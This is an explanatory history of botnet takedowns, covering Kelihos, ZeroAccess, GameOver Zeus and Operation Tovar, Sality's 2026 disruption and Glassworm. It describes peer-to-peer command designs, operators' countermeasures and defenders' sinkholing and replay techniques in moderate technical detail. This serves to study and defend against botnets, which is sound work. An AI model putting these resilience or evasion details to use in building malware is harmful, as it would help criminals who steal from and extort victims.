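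By May, the vast majority of the bots were contacting only the FBI's servers. There were 52,755 infected computers in one count and 35,909 in a later one. The FBI left the malware in place and passed the computers' addresses to internet providers, which could warn the owners. Some computers that had been switched off first contacted the sinkhole weeks into the operation, so Peterson asked for 30 days to keep sending out the new lists.

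The earlier operations against Kelihos had also succeeded technically, but the same man rebuilt the botnet after each one. The 2017 operation differed in that he was in custody.

### ZeroAccess: easy to sinkhole, but long-lived

Rossow and colleagues noted that ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer families although it was fairly simple to sinkhole. They concluded that technical resilience cannot fully explain how long a botnet lasts. ZeroAccess is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it may have been using the vulnerable design for only 18 months when the study tested it. Rossow and colleagues date its first version to 2009, but Pearce and colleagues found that it got its peer-to-peer network only in May 2011.

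The general point still stands, because a botnet can survive if nobody has attacked it yet. Symantec only began looking for a way to sinkhole ZeroAccess in March 2013. On 29 June, while its engineers were still testing their plan, the botnet's operators sent some bots an update that fixed the weakness. Symantec (2013) thought that a research report published in May might have prompted them. It did not name the report, but Rossow and colleagues presented their study that month. They had discussed this risk and tried to describe their results so that operators could not use them directly.

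The update went to one of the two main groups of bots, and in mid-July Symantec attacked the other before the operators could update it too. In the first full week, an average of 797,235 addresses a day were active in that group, and Symantec captured 58.7% of them (Gibb, 2013, *Lessons learned*). ZeroAccess had 1.6 to 1.8 million active bots a day in May, before the update, so Symantec had taken about a quarter of the whole botnet. The forecast by Rossow and colleagues was right about the method, but they had tested a botnet that did not change during the test, and they published before anyone had carried out the attack.

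### The December 2013 action against ZeroAccess

By this time ZeroAccess made its money mainly from click fraud. Advertisers pay for each click on an online ad, and the website that shows the ad receives a share. Some bots opened websites in a hidden window and clicked the ads. Others waited for the computer's owner to click a search result, then sent them to an advertiser's site instead. Pearce and colleagues estimated that advertisers lost roughly $100,000 a day, with a wide margin of error.

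The peer-to-peer network delivered the click-fraud programs to the bots, but the programs took their instructions from central servers. On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol acted against those servers. Microsoft had a court order to block traffic between computers in the United States and 18 addresses in Europe, and it took over 49 domains (Microsoft, 2013). Police in five European countries carried out searches and seizures at the same time. Microsoft said that more than 800,000 bots were active on any given day and that it did not expect to eliminate the botnet.

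Nobody had touched the peer-to-peer network. Brett Stone-Gross, a co-author of the 2012 study, pointed out in Krebs on Security's *Europol, Microsoft Kneecap Click-Fraud Botnet* (2013) that the operators could use it to send the bots a new program and start again. The operators did so within hours, and some of the fraud resumed. By the next morning the new servers were down as well. The operators then sent out programs that stopped all click fraud and contained the words "WHITE FLAG".

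The operators gave up even though they could still command their bots after losing their servers. Pearce and colleagues say that their reasons are unknown. One possible reason is the risk to the people behind the payments. Microsoft had sued eight unnamed operators, and anyone who sold the fraudulent clicks would have seen their traffic collapse at the takedown. Restarting the fraud made these sellers easier to identify, because their traffic jumped when the new program arrived. Pearce and colleagues used both changes and lists of infected addresses to pick out 54 sellers whose clicks came mostly from ZeroAccess. Their analysis appeared a year later, so it cannot have influenced the operators, but the operators may have expected a similar one.

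The surrender ended on 21 March 2014, when the operators used the peer-to-peer network to restart click fraud, this time without redirecting people's searches. Dell SecureWorks' *ZeroAccess botnet resumes click fraud activity after six month break* (2015) reports that the activity stopped in July 2014 and resumed on 15 January 2015, so the bots were still accepting orders more than a year after the takedown.

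The botnet was much smaller by then. Dell SecureWorks saw 55,208 addresses over nine days in January 2015, less than 7% of the number of bots Microsoft had reported for a single day in 2013. The operators had made no measurable attempt to infect new computers since the takedown, so they were using what remained of the old botnet, which shrank as owners cleaned or replaced their machines.

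## GameOver Zeus and Operation Tovar, 2011 to 2014

The Zeus botnet in the 2012 study, usually called GameOver Zeus, stole from bank accounts and was one of the two families that Rossow and colleagues judged highly resilient to sinkholing. Researchers attacked it twice in 2012, and each time the operators recovered. On 30 May 2014 the researchers attacked it again, this time with police, courts, domain registries and internet providers. The operators never regained control of the botnet after this operation, which was called Tovar.

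### Why the operators gave up their central servers

Zeus appeared around 2005 as a kit for stealing passwords and bank details. Its author, known online as Slavik, sold it to other criminals for $4,000, according to *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* (Andriesse, 2018). Each buyer ran a separate botnet from a central server. In 2010 Slavik announced that he would stop supporting the kit. By then he was working closely with bank thieves who called themselves the "business club", according to *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a history of the group for the Dutch security company Fox-IT.

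The group had a private version of Zeus that used central servers and could compute domain names as a fallback. On 11 September 2011 the operators sent their bots an update that linked them into a peer-to-peer network. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives that date. The operators could convert their old bots through the central servers, so they did not have to infect new computers. At first the bots also kept contacting a server file named gameover2.php, which gave the botnet its name.

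Researchers and police had routinely attacked Zeus botnets through their servers. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes the server as a single point of failure that GameOver's peer-to-peer design removed. Sandee thinks the operators first intended the peer-to-peer network as a backup for recovering from takedowns, and only later made it their main channel.

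In March 2012, months after the change, Microsoft obtained a court order to seize 147 domains and some servers that Zeus and related botnets used, but this had no effect on the peer-to-peer version. Sandee thinks the case did some harm, because it revealed so much of what researchers knew that many of the criminals changed their online identities.

### Bots, relays and command servers

GameOver Zeus had three layers. The peer-to-peer network was at the bottom, relay servers were in the middle, and the command servers that the thieves used were at the top.

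Bots in the lowest layer passed two kinds of files to one another. One contained settings, such as which banks' websites the malware should tamper with, and the operators updated it about once a day. The other was the malware itself, which they updated about once a week. Each bot checked which versions its peers had and downloaded anything newer, much as Conficker's bots did. The operators signed both files, so defenders could not forge an update.

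Stolen data and day-to-day orders took a separate route through proxies. The operators chose these from the routable bots and announced them in signed messages that spread from peer to peer. Each bot kept a list of up to 20 proxies and sent its stolen data to one of them. The proxy passed the data to a relay server, which passed it to a command server, and orders came back the same way. As in Storm, these layers hid the operators' servers from anyone who examined a bot.

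The thieves probably kept central servers because their method required messages to arrive within seconds or minutes. When a customer of a targeted bank logged in, the malware added a field to the login page that asked for a security code, then displayed a "please wait" message. Meanwhile, a thief used the customer's details to log in to the real account and prepare a transfer. If the bank asked for another code, the thief typed a question that appeared on the victim's screen. Files that spread from bot to bot would have been far too slow for this, but the proxies gave the thief a live connection to a particular computer.

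Sandee, Werner and Peterson report that losses from these thefts ranged from $10,000 to $6.9 million. The FBI put the total at more than $100 million, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014).

### Up to 27 botnets on one network

Sandee found that the network carried up to 27 botnets, each with its own command server and each run by a different person or group. A few of these existed only for testing, and some operators hardly used theirs. According to the talk at Black Hat, there were more than 20 affiliates, and Sandee puts the whole business club at over 50 people. Members typically paid an entrance fee and a share of their profits.

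Each copy of the malware contained a number that determined which command server it belonged to. An operator used a website to produce copies with the right number, then spread them, often through spam from the Cutwail botnet. Suppose bots A and C carry one group's number and their peer B carries another's. B can pass an update from A to C and serve as a proxy for both, but the people who run B have no control over A or C.

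This let the operators use the same network for different purposes. Most of them stole from bank accounts. Some had their bots install CryptoLocker, which encrypted the files on a computer and demanded payment for the key. They mostly limited it to the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, because it was only in English. Sandee estimates that victims paid about $3 million in all, while the Department of Justice cites an estimate of more than $27 million in the first two months.

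Operators used a few of the botnets for espionage instead of theft, searching computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for secret government documents and the names of intelligence officers.

Slavik alone sent updates and settings to the whole network, and sending them required the secret signing key. In principle he could have replaced the malware on every operator's bots. The other operators also relied on him and his support staff to defend the network. The group had a special version of the bot that recorded attacks in detail, and used these records to fix the weaknesses that researchers exploited.

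Each group decided what its own bots would steal, but Slavik alone held the network's key and decided what software all the bots would run. Sandee writes that one could see the business club as having no true hierarchy, only suppliers and customers of criminal services. That describes the thefts well, but not Slavik's control of the network.

GameOver's operators shared one peer-to-peer network, unlike Srizbi's, who had separate pools of bots and could recover separately. All of GameOver's operators benefited from the network's resilience, but a successful attack on it would cut them all off at once.

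### The first attack, in April 2012

A GameOver bot contacted its neighbours every 30 minutes and dropped those that repeatedly failed to answer. This kept its peer list up to date as people switched their computers on and off. A sinkhole therefore had to imitate a working bot to stay on the list. A bot tested new peers before accepting them and never listed the same address twice, so a defender who wanted to replace 50 peers needed 50 addresses.

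The researchers found a weakness in how the bots handled peer IDs. If a bot received a message with an ID already in its peer list but from a new address, it treated the peer as having moved and updated the address. A defender could therefore pose as a listed peer and replace its address with that of a sinkhole. This worked directly only on routable bots, which then passed the sinkhole addresses on to the others.

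The researchers began the attack on 27 April 2012. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, was monitoring the network and saw a sharp drop in the number of bots that contacted the team's system. On 10 May the operators responded by flooding the sinkholes with traffic and sending out an update. The update blocked a list of address ranges. It also limited how many peers a bot would accept from the same block of 4,096 neighbouring addresses, so that defenders could no longer fill a peer list from a single network.

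Even so, the researchers kept about 20% of the bots. These were non-routable bots whose peer lists contained only sinkholes. They never received the update because the operators had to send it through the botnet's own network, and the researchers had already cut these bots off from it.

### The second attack and its limits

The researchers attacked again later in 2012, with a method that needed fewer addresses. They changed a few entries in each peer list to sinkholes and altered the rest so that they led nowhere. The bots' half-hourly checks, which had made sinkholing harder in the first attack, then removed the dead entries. In Andriesse's example, a list of ten peers shrank to two sinkholes after three rounds of checks, or about an hour and a half.

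To reach non-routable bots, the researchers placed helper machines in the bots' peer lists. When a bot tested a helper, the helper deliberately failed so that it would not take up a place in the list. But the test had opened the bot's firewall to replies, and the researchers used this opening to alter the other entries.

This attack sinkholed about 97% of the bots, but it could not last, and it didn't stop the thefts. The bots could no longer pass updates to one another, but they still had their lists of proxies, through which they could keep sending stolen data to the command servers and receiving orders.

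The bots also had a fallback. According to Rossow and colleagues, a bot that had received no update for seven days first tried some addresses built into the malware. If those failed, it computed 1,000 domain names for that week and tried them from a random starting point. The operators needed to register only one of these names and publish a fresh peer list there. (Stone-Gross wrote in 2012 that the bots computed 1,000 names a day, but later accounts agree on 1,000 a week.)

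Andriesse describes another trigger for the fallback: a peer list that had not changed between two rounds of checks. The researchers avoided this by inserting temporary entries and replacing them every 30 minutes. They could not get around the seven-day limit, because they could not sign an update. Unless the researchers also controlled the domain names, the bots would eventually reconnect to the operators.

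The operators also responded to the second attack. They made each bot count how often other machines contacted it and block those that did so too often, a measure Andriesse calls an overreaction. This slowed down anyone trying to count the bots or alter many peer lists, including Rossow's team during its count in November 2012. But defenders could now make a bot block one of its real peers by sending it a stream of messages that appeared to come from that peer.

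In June 2013 the operators changed the encryption so that the key for each message depended on the ID of the bot receiving it. The researchers had been changing the IDs of their own machines to avoid detection. When a bot contacted one of these machines, the researchers did not know which of the machine's IDs the bot had used to encrypt the message, so they could not decrypt it.

### Preparing Operation Tovar

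By 2014 the researchers had concluded that attacking one part of the botnet at a time would not work. They needed help from people who could seize servers, redirect domain names and cut off internet connections, which required court orders and police in several countries. Everyone involved had to prepare in secret, because the operators could update all their bots if they learned of the plan.

Caldwell (2014), in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus*, gives the dates. On 7 May Ukrainian authorities seized and copied important command servers in Kiev and Donetsk. On 19 May prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained sealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they identified as Slavik. On 28 May the US government obtained civil court orders under laws against ongoing fraud and illegal interception of communications. In its *Motion for Temporary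 Restraining Order*, the Department of Justice had asked the court to act under seal and without first hearing the defendants.

The main attack began on Friday 30 May and continued through the weekend. Europol's cybercrime centre in The Hague took the early shift and an FBI team in the United States took the late one. Experts from companies such as CrowdStrike and Dell SecureWorks were present or on call. This account of the operations rooms comes from *Botnet Takedowns*, by Addis and Garrick. Garrick was the senior investigating officer at Britain's National Crime Agency.

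### Four routes to close at once

The operators could reach their bots in four ways, and the defenders had to close all of them.

| Route | What would have happened if it had stayed open | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Peer lists | Bots would have passed on the operators' next update | Replaced the peers with sinkholes |
| Proxy bots | Stolen data and orders would have kept flowing | Inserted false proxies and had providers cut off the real ones |
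| Generated domain names | Isolated bots would have found new peers after about a week | Had registries redirect or block the names |
| Relay and command servers | The operators could have reacted in the first few hours | Seized the servers |

Addis and Garrick describe the attack on the peer-to-peer network as a "replay attack", in which a defender records a genuine message and sends it again later. Rossow and colleagues had found that Zeus was vulnerable to this. The signature on a message proved that the operators had written it, but not that it was new.

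The proxies were harder to replace than the peers. A bot switched to a new proxy only when its current one, or the server behind it, stopped responding. False proxies would therefore have gone unused in the bots' lists while the real ones still worked, so the defenders needed internet providers to make the real ones unreachable. Addis and Garrick list removing "supernodes" from the pool of addresses that providers assign to customers, which probably refers to this step.

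The 1,000 weekly domain names had six possible endings. Four US registries managed five of them, and some helped voluntarily while others required a court order. An American court had no power over the sixth, Russia's .ru, but the Russian registry blocked registration of the .ru names. As a further precaution, the US court ordered 20 American internet providers to block connections to those names.

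This was a much smaller job than blocking Conficker's names, which had taken more than a hundred registries, because GameOver's operators had chosen a fallback that five registries could close. The defenders also pointed the names under the five American-run endings to a web server that offered a peer list of their own, so that a bot looking for its operators would end up in the sinkhole.

The number of countries where servers were seized is less clear. Addis and Garrick give 11, but Caldwell names only seven (Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United Kingdom). In another speech that day (Department of Justice, 2014), the Deputy Attorney General said the criminals had infrastructure in half a dozen countries. The figure of 11 may be the number of countries that took part in the operation, since the Department of Justice's announcement lists police from 11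 countries besides the United States, and Addis and Garrick also mention 11 nations sharing intelligence.

Seizing the servers alone would not have been enough, because the operators' hosting company could replace a blocked address within a few business days, and bots with working peers would then have learned of the new servers. But the seizures gave the defenders time to spread the false peer lists. According to CrowdStrike's *Gameover*, the seizures were meant to keep the operators from regaining control in the first few hours. Once the lists had spread, new servers were of little use because the operators could no longer tell the bots about them.

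The operation was still a close contest. Caldwell says the criminals tried countermeasures throughout the weekend. Andriesse says the security company McAfee almost ruined the attack by leaking information.

### What happened to the bots

The bots' traffic collapsed late on 30 May, rose briefly the next day and then fell to almost nothing, according to CERT Polska records reported in Threatpost's *GameOver Zeus Takedown Shows Good Early Returns*. The operators' countermeasures may have caused the brief rise.

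On 2 June Caldwell said the operation had freed more than 300,000 computers. Later that month a government lawyer told a federal judge the number was 350,000, according to the Associated Press's *Judge lets US intercept info* (2014). The judge then granted an injunction because nobody had appeared in court to oppose it.

The Department of Justice cited estimates of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers. CrowdStrike later gave a figure of more than 2 million, which it called a lower bound, and it had tried to remove duplicates. But totals for this botnet grew quickly over time, because up to 25,000 new computers a day joined it in late 2012. Stone-Gross found 678,205 bot IDs in eleven weeks of that year, while Sandee estimates that about 200,000 bots were active at any one time.

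The most useful figures for the decline come from the government's server, which recorded a 31% drop in infected computers, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to CRN's *DOJ*. In July the Department of Justice (2014) reported that all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with this server, and that CryptoLocker could no longer encrypt files on newly infected computers. In Britain, the number of addresses contacting the sinkhole fell by two-thirds.

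Owners cleaned up GameOver much faster than they had Conficker, whose numbers fell by 37% a year in the median country. The gap is very large, although the two rates are not fully comparable, because GameOver's covers only the first month, when news coverage was heaviest, while Conficker's is an average over several years. The police had used the publicity to urge people to check their computers, and Addis and Garrick report a "massive uptake" of antivirus tools. The Shadowserver Foundation sent network owners free nightly reports of infected machines. Owners and providers also had a stronger reason to act, since GameOver had been emptying bank accounts.

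The researchers decided against removing the malware remotely, although they might have been able to. Andriesse notes that the orders from the command servers, unlike the updates, had no protection against forgery, so whoever controlled a bot's proxy could in principle have given that bot commands. The Department of Justice stressed that the authorities never looked at the contents of victims' computers. Seven years later, the police did delete the Emotet malware.

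The defenders left the malware in place, so they had to keep controlling the domain names and running the sinkhole. Addis and Garrick asked what would happen when the court orders expired, and whether the internet needed a "registrar of last resort" to hold such names.

### The case against Bogachev

On 2 June 2014 US authorities unsealed a 14-count indictment of Bogachev, then 30, of Anapa on Russia's Black Sea coast. It charged him with conspiracy, computer hacking, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors in Nebraska filed a separate complaint about the group's earlier use of Zeus. They had already indicted him in August 2012, but only under the nickname "lucky12345".

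Investigators linked the nickname to a person by comparing login records. Sandee, Werner and Peterson show that someone had used the same internet address to log in to both the business club's server, with full administrator rights, and a personal account in Bogachev's name. Encryption and three layers of machines had hidden his servers from anyone who examined a bot, but they did not prevent his own logins from being recorded.

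The United States offered a $3 million reward for information leading to Bogachev's capture, but he was still free when Sandee wrote in July 2015. Sandee suggests that he may have had some protection in Russia, because the espionage botnets searched for information useful to that country, but stresses that this is speculation.

Caldwell said at the time that the technical measures were "far from a complete solution" and that she expected the schemes to return. Kelihos's operator had rebuilt his botnet after each takedown until police arrested him. Bogachev was still free and still had his skills, so he could have tried to rebuild his.

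### A successor without the peer-to-peer network

A new variant, which researchers called "newGOZ", appeared within six weeks. The security company SecureWorks saw criminals spreading it by spam from at least 10 July 2014 (Keizer, *Feds declare big win over Cryptolocker ransomware*). It had no peer-to-peer network and relied on more centralized infrastructure.

SecureWorks thought the original group was behind the new botnet and was starting again after losing its servers. Sandee thinks the original author probably gave away the source code as a distraction, in which case other people may have run the new botnet while the author moved on to something else.

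The evidence does not settle whether the variant was a decoy or a failed attempt to rebuild. It was active only briefly and then disappeared, which fits both. Sandee had the advantage of writing a year later, when he knew how it had ended, whereas SecureWorks judged it within days of its appearance. But the group had an obvious reason to rebuild quickly, and a central server is easier to set up than a peer-to-peer network.

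The people behind GameOver Zeus were harder to remove than the botnet. SecureWorks calls the business club GOLD EVERGREEN, and its *Evolution of the GOLD EVERGREEN Threat Group* found that many of the same criminals had worked together in different forms for more than 15 years. They changed their malware as banks improved security controls and defenders took down the group's infrastructure.

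## Sality: a peer-to-peer botnet disrupted in 2026

Sality, the other botnet that Rossow and colleagues had judged highly resilient to sinkholing, outlasted GameOver Zeus by twelve years. It ran for 23 years, until 31 August 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike cut its bots off from one another and authorities in four countries acted against its domains. Sality's bots rated one another by how reliably they answered, which made it hard for defenders to push real bots out of peer lists. But the operator could not change the rating rules once the malware had spread, and defenders eventually used those rules to disrupt the botnet.

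### From a password stealer to a peer-to-peer network

Sality first appeared in June 2003. *Sality* (Falliere, 2011), a study for Symantec, traces the name to "Salavat City", a Russian town mentioned in early copies. Those copies recorded what people typed, collected their passwords and e-mailed the results to fixed addresses. The malware's author had no easy way to update them.

Later versions downloaded more malware from web addresses built into the code. If defenders blocked those addresses, newly infected computers were useless to the operator. Around the beginning of 2008 the author therefore added a peer-to-peer network, which carried numbered, signed lists of web addresses for bots to download programs from. When two bots made contact, the bot with the older list took the newer list, much as Conficker's bots did with their updates. Most of the programs sent or relayed spam. Others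 stole passwords, and one from February 2011 tried to break into internet telephone accounts.

Sality is a virus in the strict sense, meaning that it attaches itself to program files and runs whenever somebody opens one. It spread through USB sticks and shared network drives. Each infected file carried a copy of the bot's peer list, with up to 1,000 entries, so a newly infected computer already had peers to contact.

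### How the bots rated one another

Every 40 minutes, a Sality bot contacted all the peers in its list and adjusted a score for each. A correct answer raised the score by one, and a missing or malformed answer lowered it by one. Bots did not share their scores, so a defender could not spread false ratings through the network.

Each bot used the scores to choose which peers to keep and which to recommend. When another bot asked for a contact, it sent one peer chosen at random from those with a positive score. It replaced an old entry with a new one only if the old one's score was negative. In the more recent versions that Falliere examined, a bot deleted any peer whose score had fallen to −30.

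Suppose bot A is always switched on and has listed peer B for 30 days. At 36 checks a day, B has earned 1,080 points. If B then goes offline, it will take another 30 days of failed checks before B's score turns negative and a new entry can replace it. A defender's machine that joins today starts at zero. The scheme therefore favoured old peers over new ones, unlike Kelihos's bots, which had favoured new ones.

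Falliere concluded that no single false peer could seriously destabilise the network. He mentioned that a group of them might, but did not pursue the idea.

### What the 2012 tests could not do

Rossow and colleagues got false peers into the network without much trouble. Their sinkholes followed Sality's rules strictly and earned high scores, and bots then passed the sinkholes' addresses on to many non-routable bots. But a sinkholing attack also has to remove the real peers, which had high scores too.

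The researchers found that forged announcements were one way to do this. When a bot received an announcement from an address already in its list, it updated the stored port, a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a computer. If a forged announcement gave the wrong port, a well-rated entry no longer reached the other bot. Falliere had described the same rule as a protection, because it kept a defender from filling a list with many entries for one machine.

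The forged announcements could not reach non-routable bots, so the researchers could not remove the well-rated peers from those bots' lists. Such a bot might have sinkholes in its list and still fetch orders from a real peer. Judging by the 2012 sensor counts, most of Sality's bots were non-routable. The researchers called the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing".

Sality had no fallback channel, but as with ZeroAccess, one of the programs it had installed might have been able to reconnect the bots.

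### The operation of 31 August 2026

CrowdStrike's *Inside the Sality Botnet Disruption Operation* (2026) describes an attack on the peer lists from inside the network. Together with the action by the authorities, it had five parts:

1. CrowdStrike's machines joined the network and posed as reliable peers, so that bots gave them good scores.
2. They removed the best-connected real bots, the routable ones that held the network together, from other bots' peer lists.
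3. They put the addresses of sinkholes into the emptied lists.
4. They isolated non-routable bots when these called in to check their peers.
5. The authorities took over domains from which the bots could have downloaded new malware.

The fourth part dealt with the bots that had defeated the 2012 tests. When one of these bots checked a peer that was really one of CrowdStrike's machines, the bot opened its firewall to a reply, as GameOver's bots had done in the second attack of 2012. Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* quotes CrowdStrike calling this method "protocol-level manipulation during peer verification".

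Rossow and colleagues had come close to this. Their sinkholes were already in the peer lists of non-routable bots, and these bots contacted the sinkholes every 40 minutes, but the researchers knew of no way to use that contact to dislodge the well-rated peers. One of the researchers, Tillmann Werner, also worked on the 2026 operation, which he called "the most complex botnet takeover we have ever done", according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026).

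The domains mattered because a bot that has lost its peers may still have the web addresses from its last order. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* explains that infected computers could have used those addresses to fetch new programs if authorities had not acted. American agencies seized domains in the United States, and authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

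The operation only partly answers the 2012 verdict, because the defenders faced a much smaller network. In 2011 Falliere saw 8,000 to 10,000 routable bots active at a time in the larger of Sality's two networks. Kleissner (2015), in *Sality*, a conference talk based on data from his tracking service, found 217 across both networks in September 2015. The two may have counted differently, but the gap is very large. With fewer routable bots, there are fewer real peers for defenders to remove and fewer places where an order can survive. The operation shows that non-routable bots can be isolated, which the 2012 tests had left in doubt, but not that the same attack would have worked on Sality at its full size.

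### A protocol the operator could not update

The operators of GameOver Zeus and ZeroAccess had defended their botnets by updating the malware. Sality's operator could send the bots any program but had no practical way to replace Sality itself. According to CrowdStrike, this was because the malware spread by infecting program files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one.

If a computer has 200 infected programs, the operator can install a new version of Sality on it, but the old version stays in those files and tries to start whenever the owner opens one. Falliere found that one computer could carry several versions, although only one could run at a time. Infected files on USB sticks and shared drives would also go on spreading the old version to other computers, and neither the operator nor an antivirus company could recall them.

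Every infected file also contained the public key for checking orders, so the operator could not change the key in existing copies and had to build a new network to use a new one. Falliere counted at least four versions of the protocol. The first two had died out by 2011, and he suspected that Sality's author had replaced the second because somebody had obtained its secret key. Version 3, from 2009, and version 4, from late 2010, both survived, but bots running one version could not exchange orders with bots running the other.

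Version 4 corrected a serious flaw in version 3. The operator had signed the list of web addresses but not the programs at those addresses, so anyone who gained control of one address could put a different program there, and the bots would run it. Falliere thought a government or a rival group could take over the entire botnet this way. Version 4's bots checked the programs' signatures as well, and could pass programs directly to one another, so they no longer depended on websites.

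The flawed version nevertheless remained the larger one. In Kleissner's counts, version 4 made up 18% of Sality's peer-to-peer addresses in July 2014 and 22% in September 2015, almost five years after its release. Sality's operator had to wait for old infections to disappear and new ones to replace them, whereas an ordinary software company would have moved most of its users to the new version by then.

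Defenders could in principle have used the flaw to remove Sality from version 3's bots, as police later did with Emotet through its update system. Kleissner considered this in 2015 but pointed out that the operator kept the programs on hacked websites, so defenders would have had to take over legitimate sites to put a removal program there. His group did control at least one of the domains, which it used as a sinkhole.

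Infecting files helped Sality last, because cleaning every infected file is very difficult, but it also made the design's mistakes permanent. In 2013, Rossow and colleagues reported that defenders could overwrite well-rated entries in a peer list. The operator had 13 years before the disruption to fix this flaw, but could not fix it in the copies already in circulation.

### Fifteen thousand computers or eleven million

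According to CrowdStrike, Sality had more than 15,000 infected computers when it was disrupted. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports Europol's figures of up to one million infected computers at the botnet's peak and more than 11 million internet addresses linked to it to date.

Some outlets reported the number of addresses as a number of machines. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices, which doesn't follow from Europol's count of addresses. Changing addresses had inflated counts of Storm within a single month, and over two decades the effect is too large to convert the total into a number of machines. CircleID correctly describes both of Europol's figures as historical reach rather than the number of computers the operator controlled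 at the end.

The peak of one million agrees with earlier measurements. In July 2011 the machine that Falliere had placed in the network communicated with more than a million addresses a day, and the 2012 sensors recorded about the same number. These are also counts of addresses rather than computers, but a count over one day is much less inflated than one over 23 years. Kleissner's 2015 estimate was higher, at about 4 million infections worldwide. However, 80% of the addresses he saw came from sinkholed domains, and some of those may have belonged to computers that had dropped out of the peer-to-peer network.

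The final number of infected computers is also uncertain. Smith reports in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* that CrowdStrike's account gave a figure of more than 33,000 when he consulted it on 4 September. The number may have risen because computers that were switched off during the operation contacted the sinkholes later, as happened with Kelihos in 2017. By either count, Sality had lost more than 95% of its bots since its peak.

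Most of this loss came long before the operation. Kleissner counted about 508,000 addresses in the peer-to-peer networks on a day in July 2014 and 321,000 on a day in September 2015. Comparing the second figure with CrowdStrike's 15,000 suggests that the botnet then shrank by roughly a quarter each year, but this is only a rough guide because Kleissner counted addresses and CrowdStrike counted computers. Nearly every antivirus program could detect Sality by 2015, but Kleissner thought it survived mainly on computers with pirated copies of Windows, whose owners had turned off updates and often had no antivirus software. A fifth of the addresses he saw were in India.

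### A small income and little attention

For about the last eight years, Sality mainly distributed EggJagger, a program that watched a computer's clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses. When the owner copied an address to make a payment, EggJagger could replace it with the thief's. CrowdStrike estimated that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way, The Record reports. That minimum works out to less than $20,000 a year, while GameOver Zeus took more than $100 million in under three years. CrowdStrike thought the amount stolen through EggJagger was enough to support one criminal with low costs, and noted that other programs may have brought in more.

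The operator may also have used Sality for personal or political reasons. According to Kapko, CrowdStrike attributed three denial-of-service attacks to the botnet. Kleissner had reported four such attacks against his own tracking service between November 2014 and June 2015. His evidence was weak, since it rested on known Sality bots being among the many computers sending traffic.

Falliere complained in 2011 that Sality had not received enough attention to build momentum against it, and Kleissner made a similar remark four years later. Its low profile probably helped it survive. More than a hundred domain registries worked together against Conficker before it did much damage. Sality attracted no comparable effort, although in 2012 it was about as large as some estimates of Conficker's size. Technical design alone therefore cannot explain why Sality lasted 23 years, just as it could not explain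 why ZeroAccess lasted so long.

### Official statements and CrowdStrike's claims

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* confirms that CrowdStrike carried out a peer-to-peer sinkhole operation with the FBI and other partners, and that American agencies seized domains. It says Sality enabled cryptocurrency theft but does not give the amount stolen, the number of infected computers or the operator's name.

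Europol said it had supported police in finding and removing parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017, and that the partners held weekly calls in the weeks before the operation. It also said that the sinkholing had made the operator's command channel inoperable, The Sofia Globe reports.

The remaining details come from CrowdStrike, including the final number of bots, the estimated theft and the operator's location. The company believes the group behind Sality works from Bashkortostan, the Russian region that includes Salavat. It also said the botnet cannot be recovered, which is the strongest claim made about the result. CrowdStrike knew the network better than anyone else involved, but it also had a commercial interest in the operation's success, and it announced that success at its own conference in Las Vegas.

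### Whether the isolation will last

CrowdStrike, Europol and the Department of Justice made their statements in the first two days after the operation, so the claim that Sality cannot recover was a forecast. The Record wrote that it was unclear whether the operator would try to rebuild the botnet or set up a replacement. The authorities announced no arrests.

The computers are still infected. Smith points out that malware already installed on them remains active, so EggJagger could keep redirecting payments to the operator even though the operator can no longer reach the bots. The Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers and national response teams to warn the owners.

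Isolated bots may also continue to spread Sality. Falliere found that a bot stopped infecting files when its peer list was empty. CrowdStrike filled the emptied lists with sinkholes to track the bots and identify victims, so any bots that still followed this rule would have kept infecting files. Files infected after the operation would carry the sinkholes' addresses, and the computers they infected would contact the defenders. Files infected earlier, such as those on a forgotten USB stick, still carry the old lists. Most of the peers on those lists are gone or isolated, but a newly infected computer that found one the defenders had missed could rejoin what remained of the network.

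The sinkholes kept control of the first Kelihos botnet, and its operator built new botnets instead. Sality's operator could do the same but would have to infect new computers. The old malware would be a poor choice, because antivirus programs have recognised it for more than a decade.

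## Glassworm: command addresses kept on public services, 2025 to 2026

Glassworm was a botnet built from software developers' computers. Its bots looked up the address of their current server on public services that people use for other purposes: the Solana blockchain, the BitTorrent file-sharing network and Google Calendar. They did not depend on one fixed server, and unlike Sality's bots, they did not contact one another. Storm's bots had found their servers through a file-sharing network in 2007, but Glassworm's operators used several services at once, and nobody can delete records from the Solana blockchain. On 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners acted against all of Glassworm's channels simultaneously. Two weeks later, very similar malware appeared.

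### From one developer to the next

CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that the operators were active by early 2025. They hid malware in extensions for code editors such as Visual Studio Code, and in packages of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. The malware ran on Windows, macOS and Linux and stole passwords and access keys. The operators used these to insert malicious code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, where developers store and share code. One infected developer could therefore pass the malware on to many others.

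The security company Koi Security drew attention to Glassworm in October 2025, after nearly a dozen infected extensions had appeared on Open VSX, an extension marketplace. Koi estimated that they had been downloaded about 35,000 times. SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Malware Returns to Open VSX, Emerges on GitHub* reports that the malware returned to Open VSX roughly two weeks after its removal.

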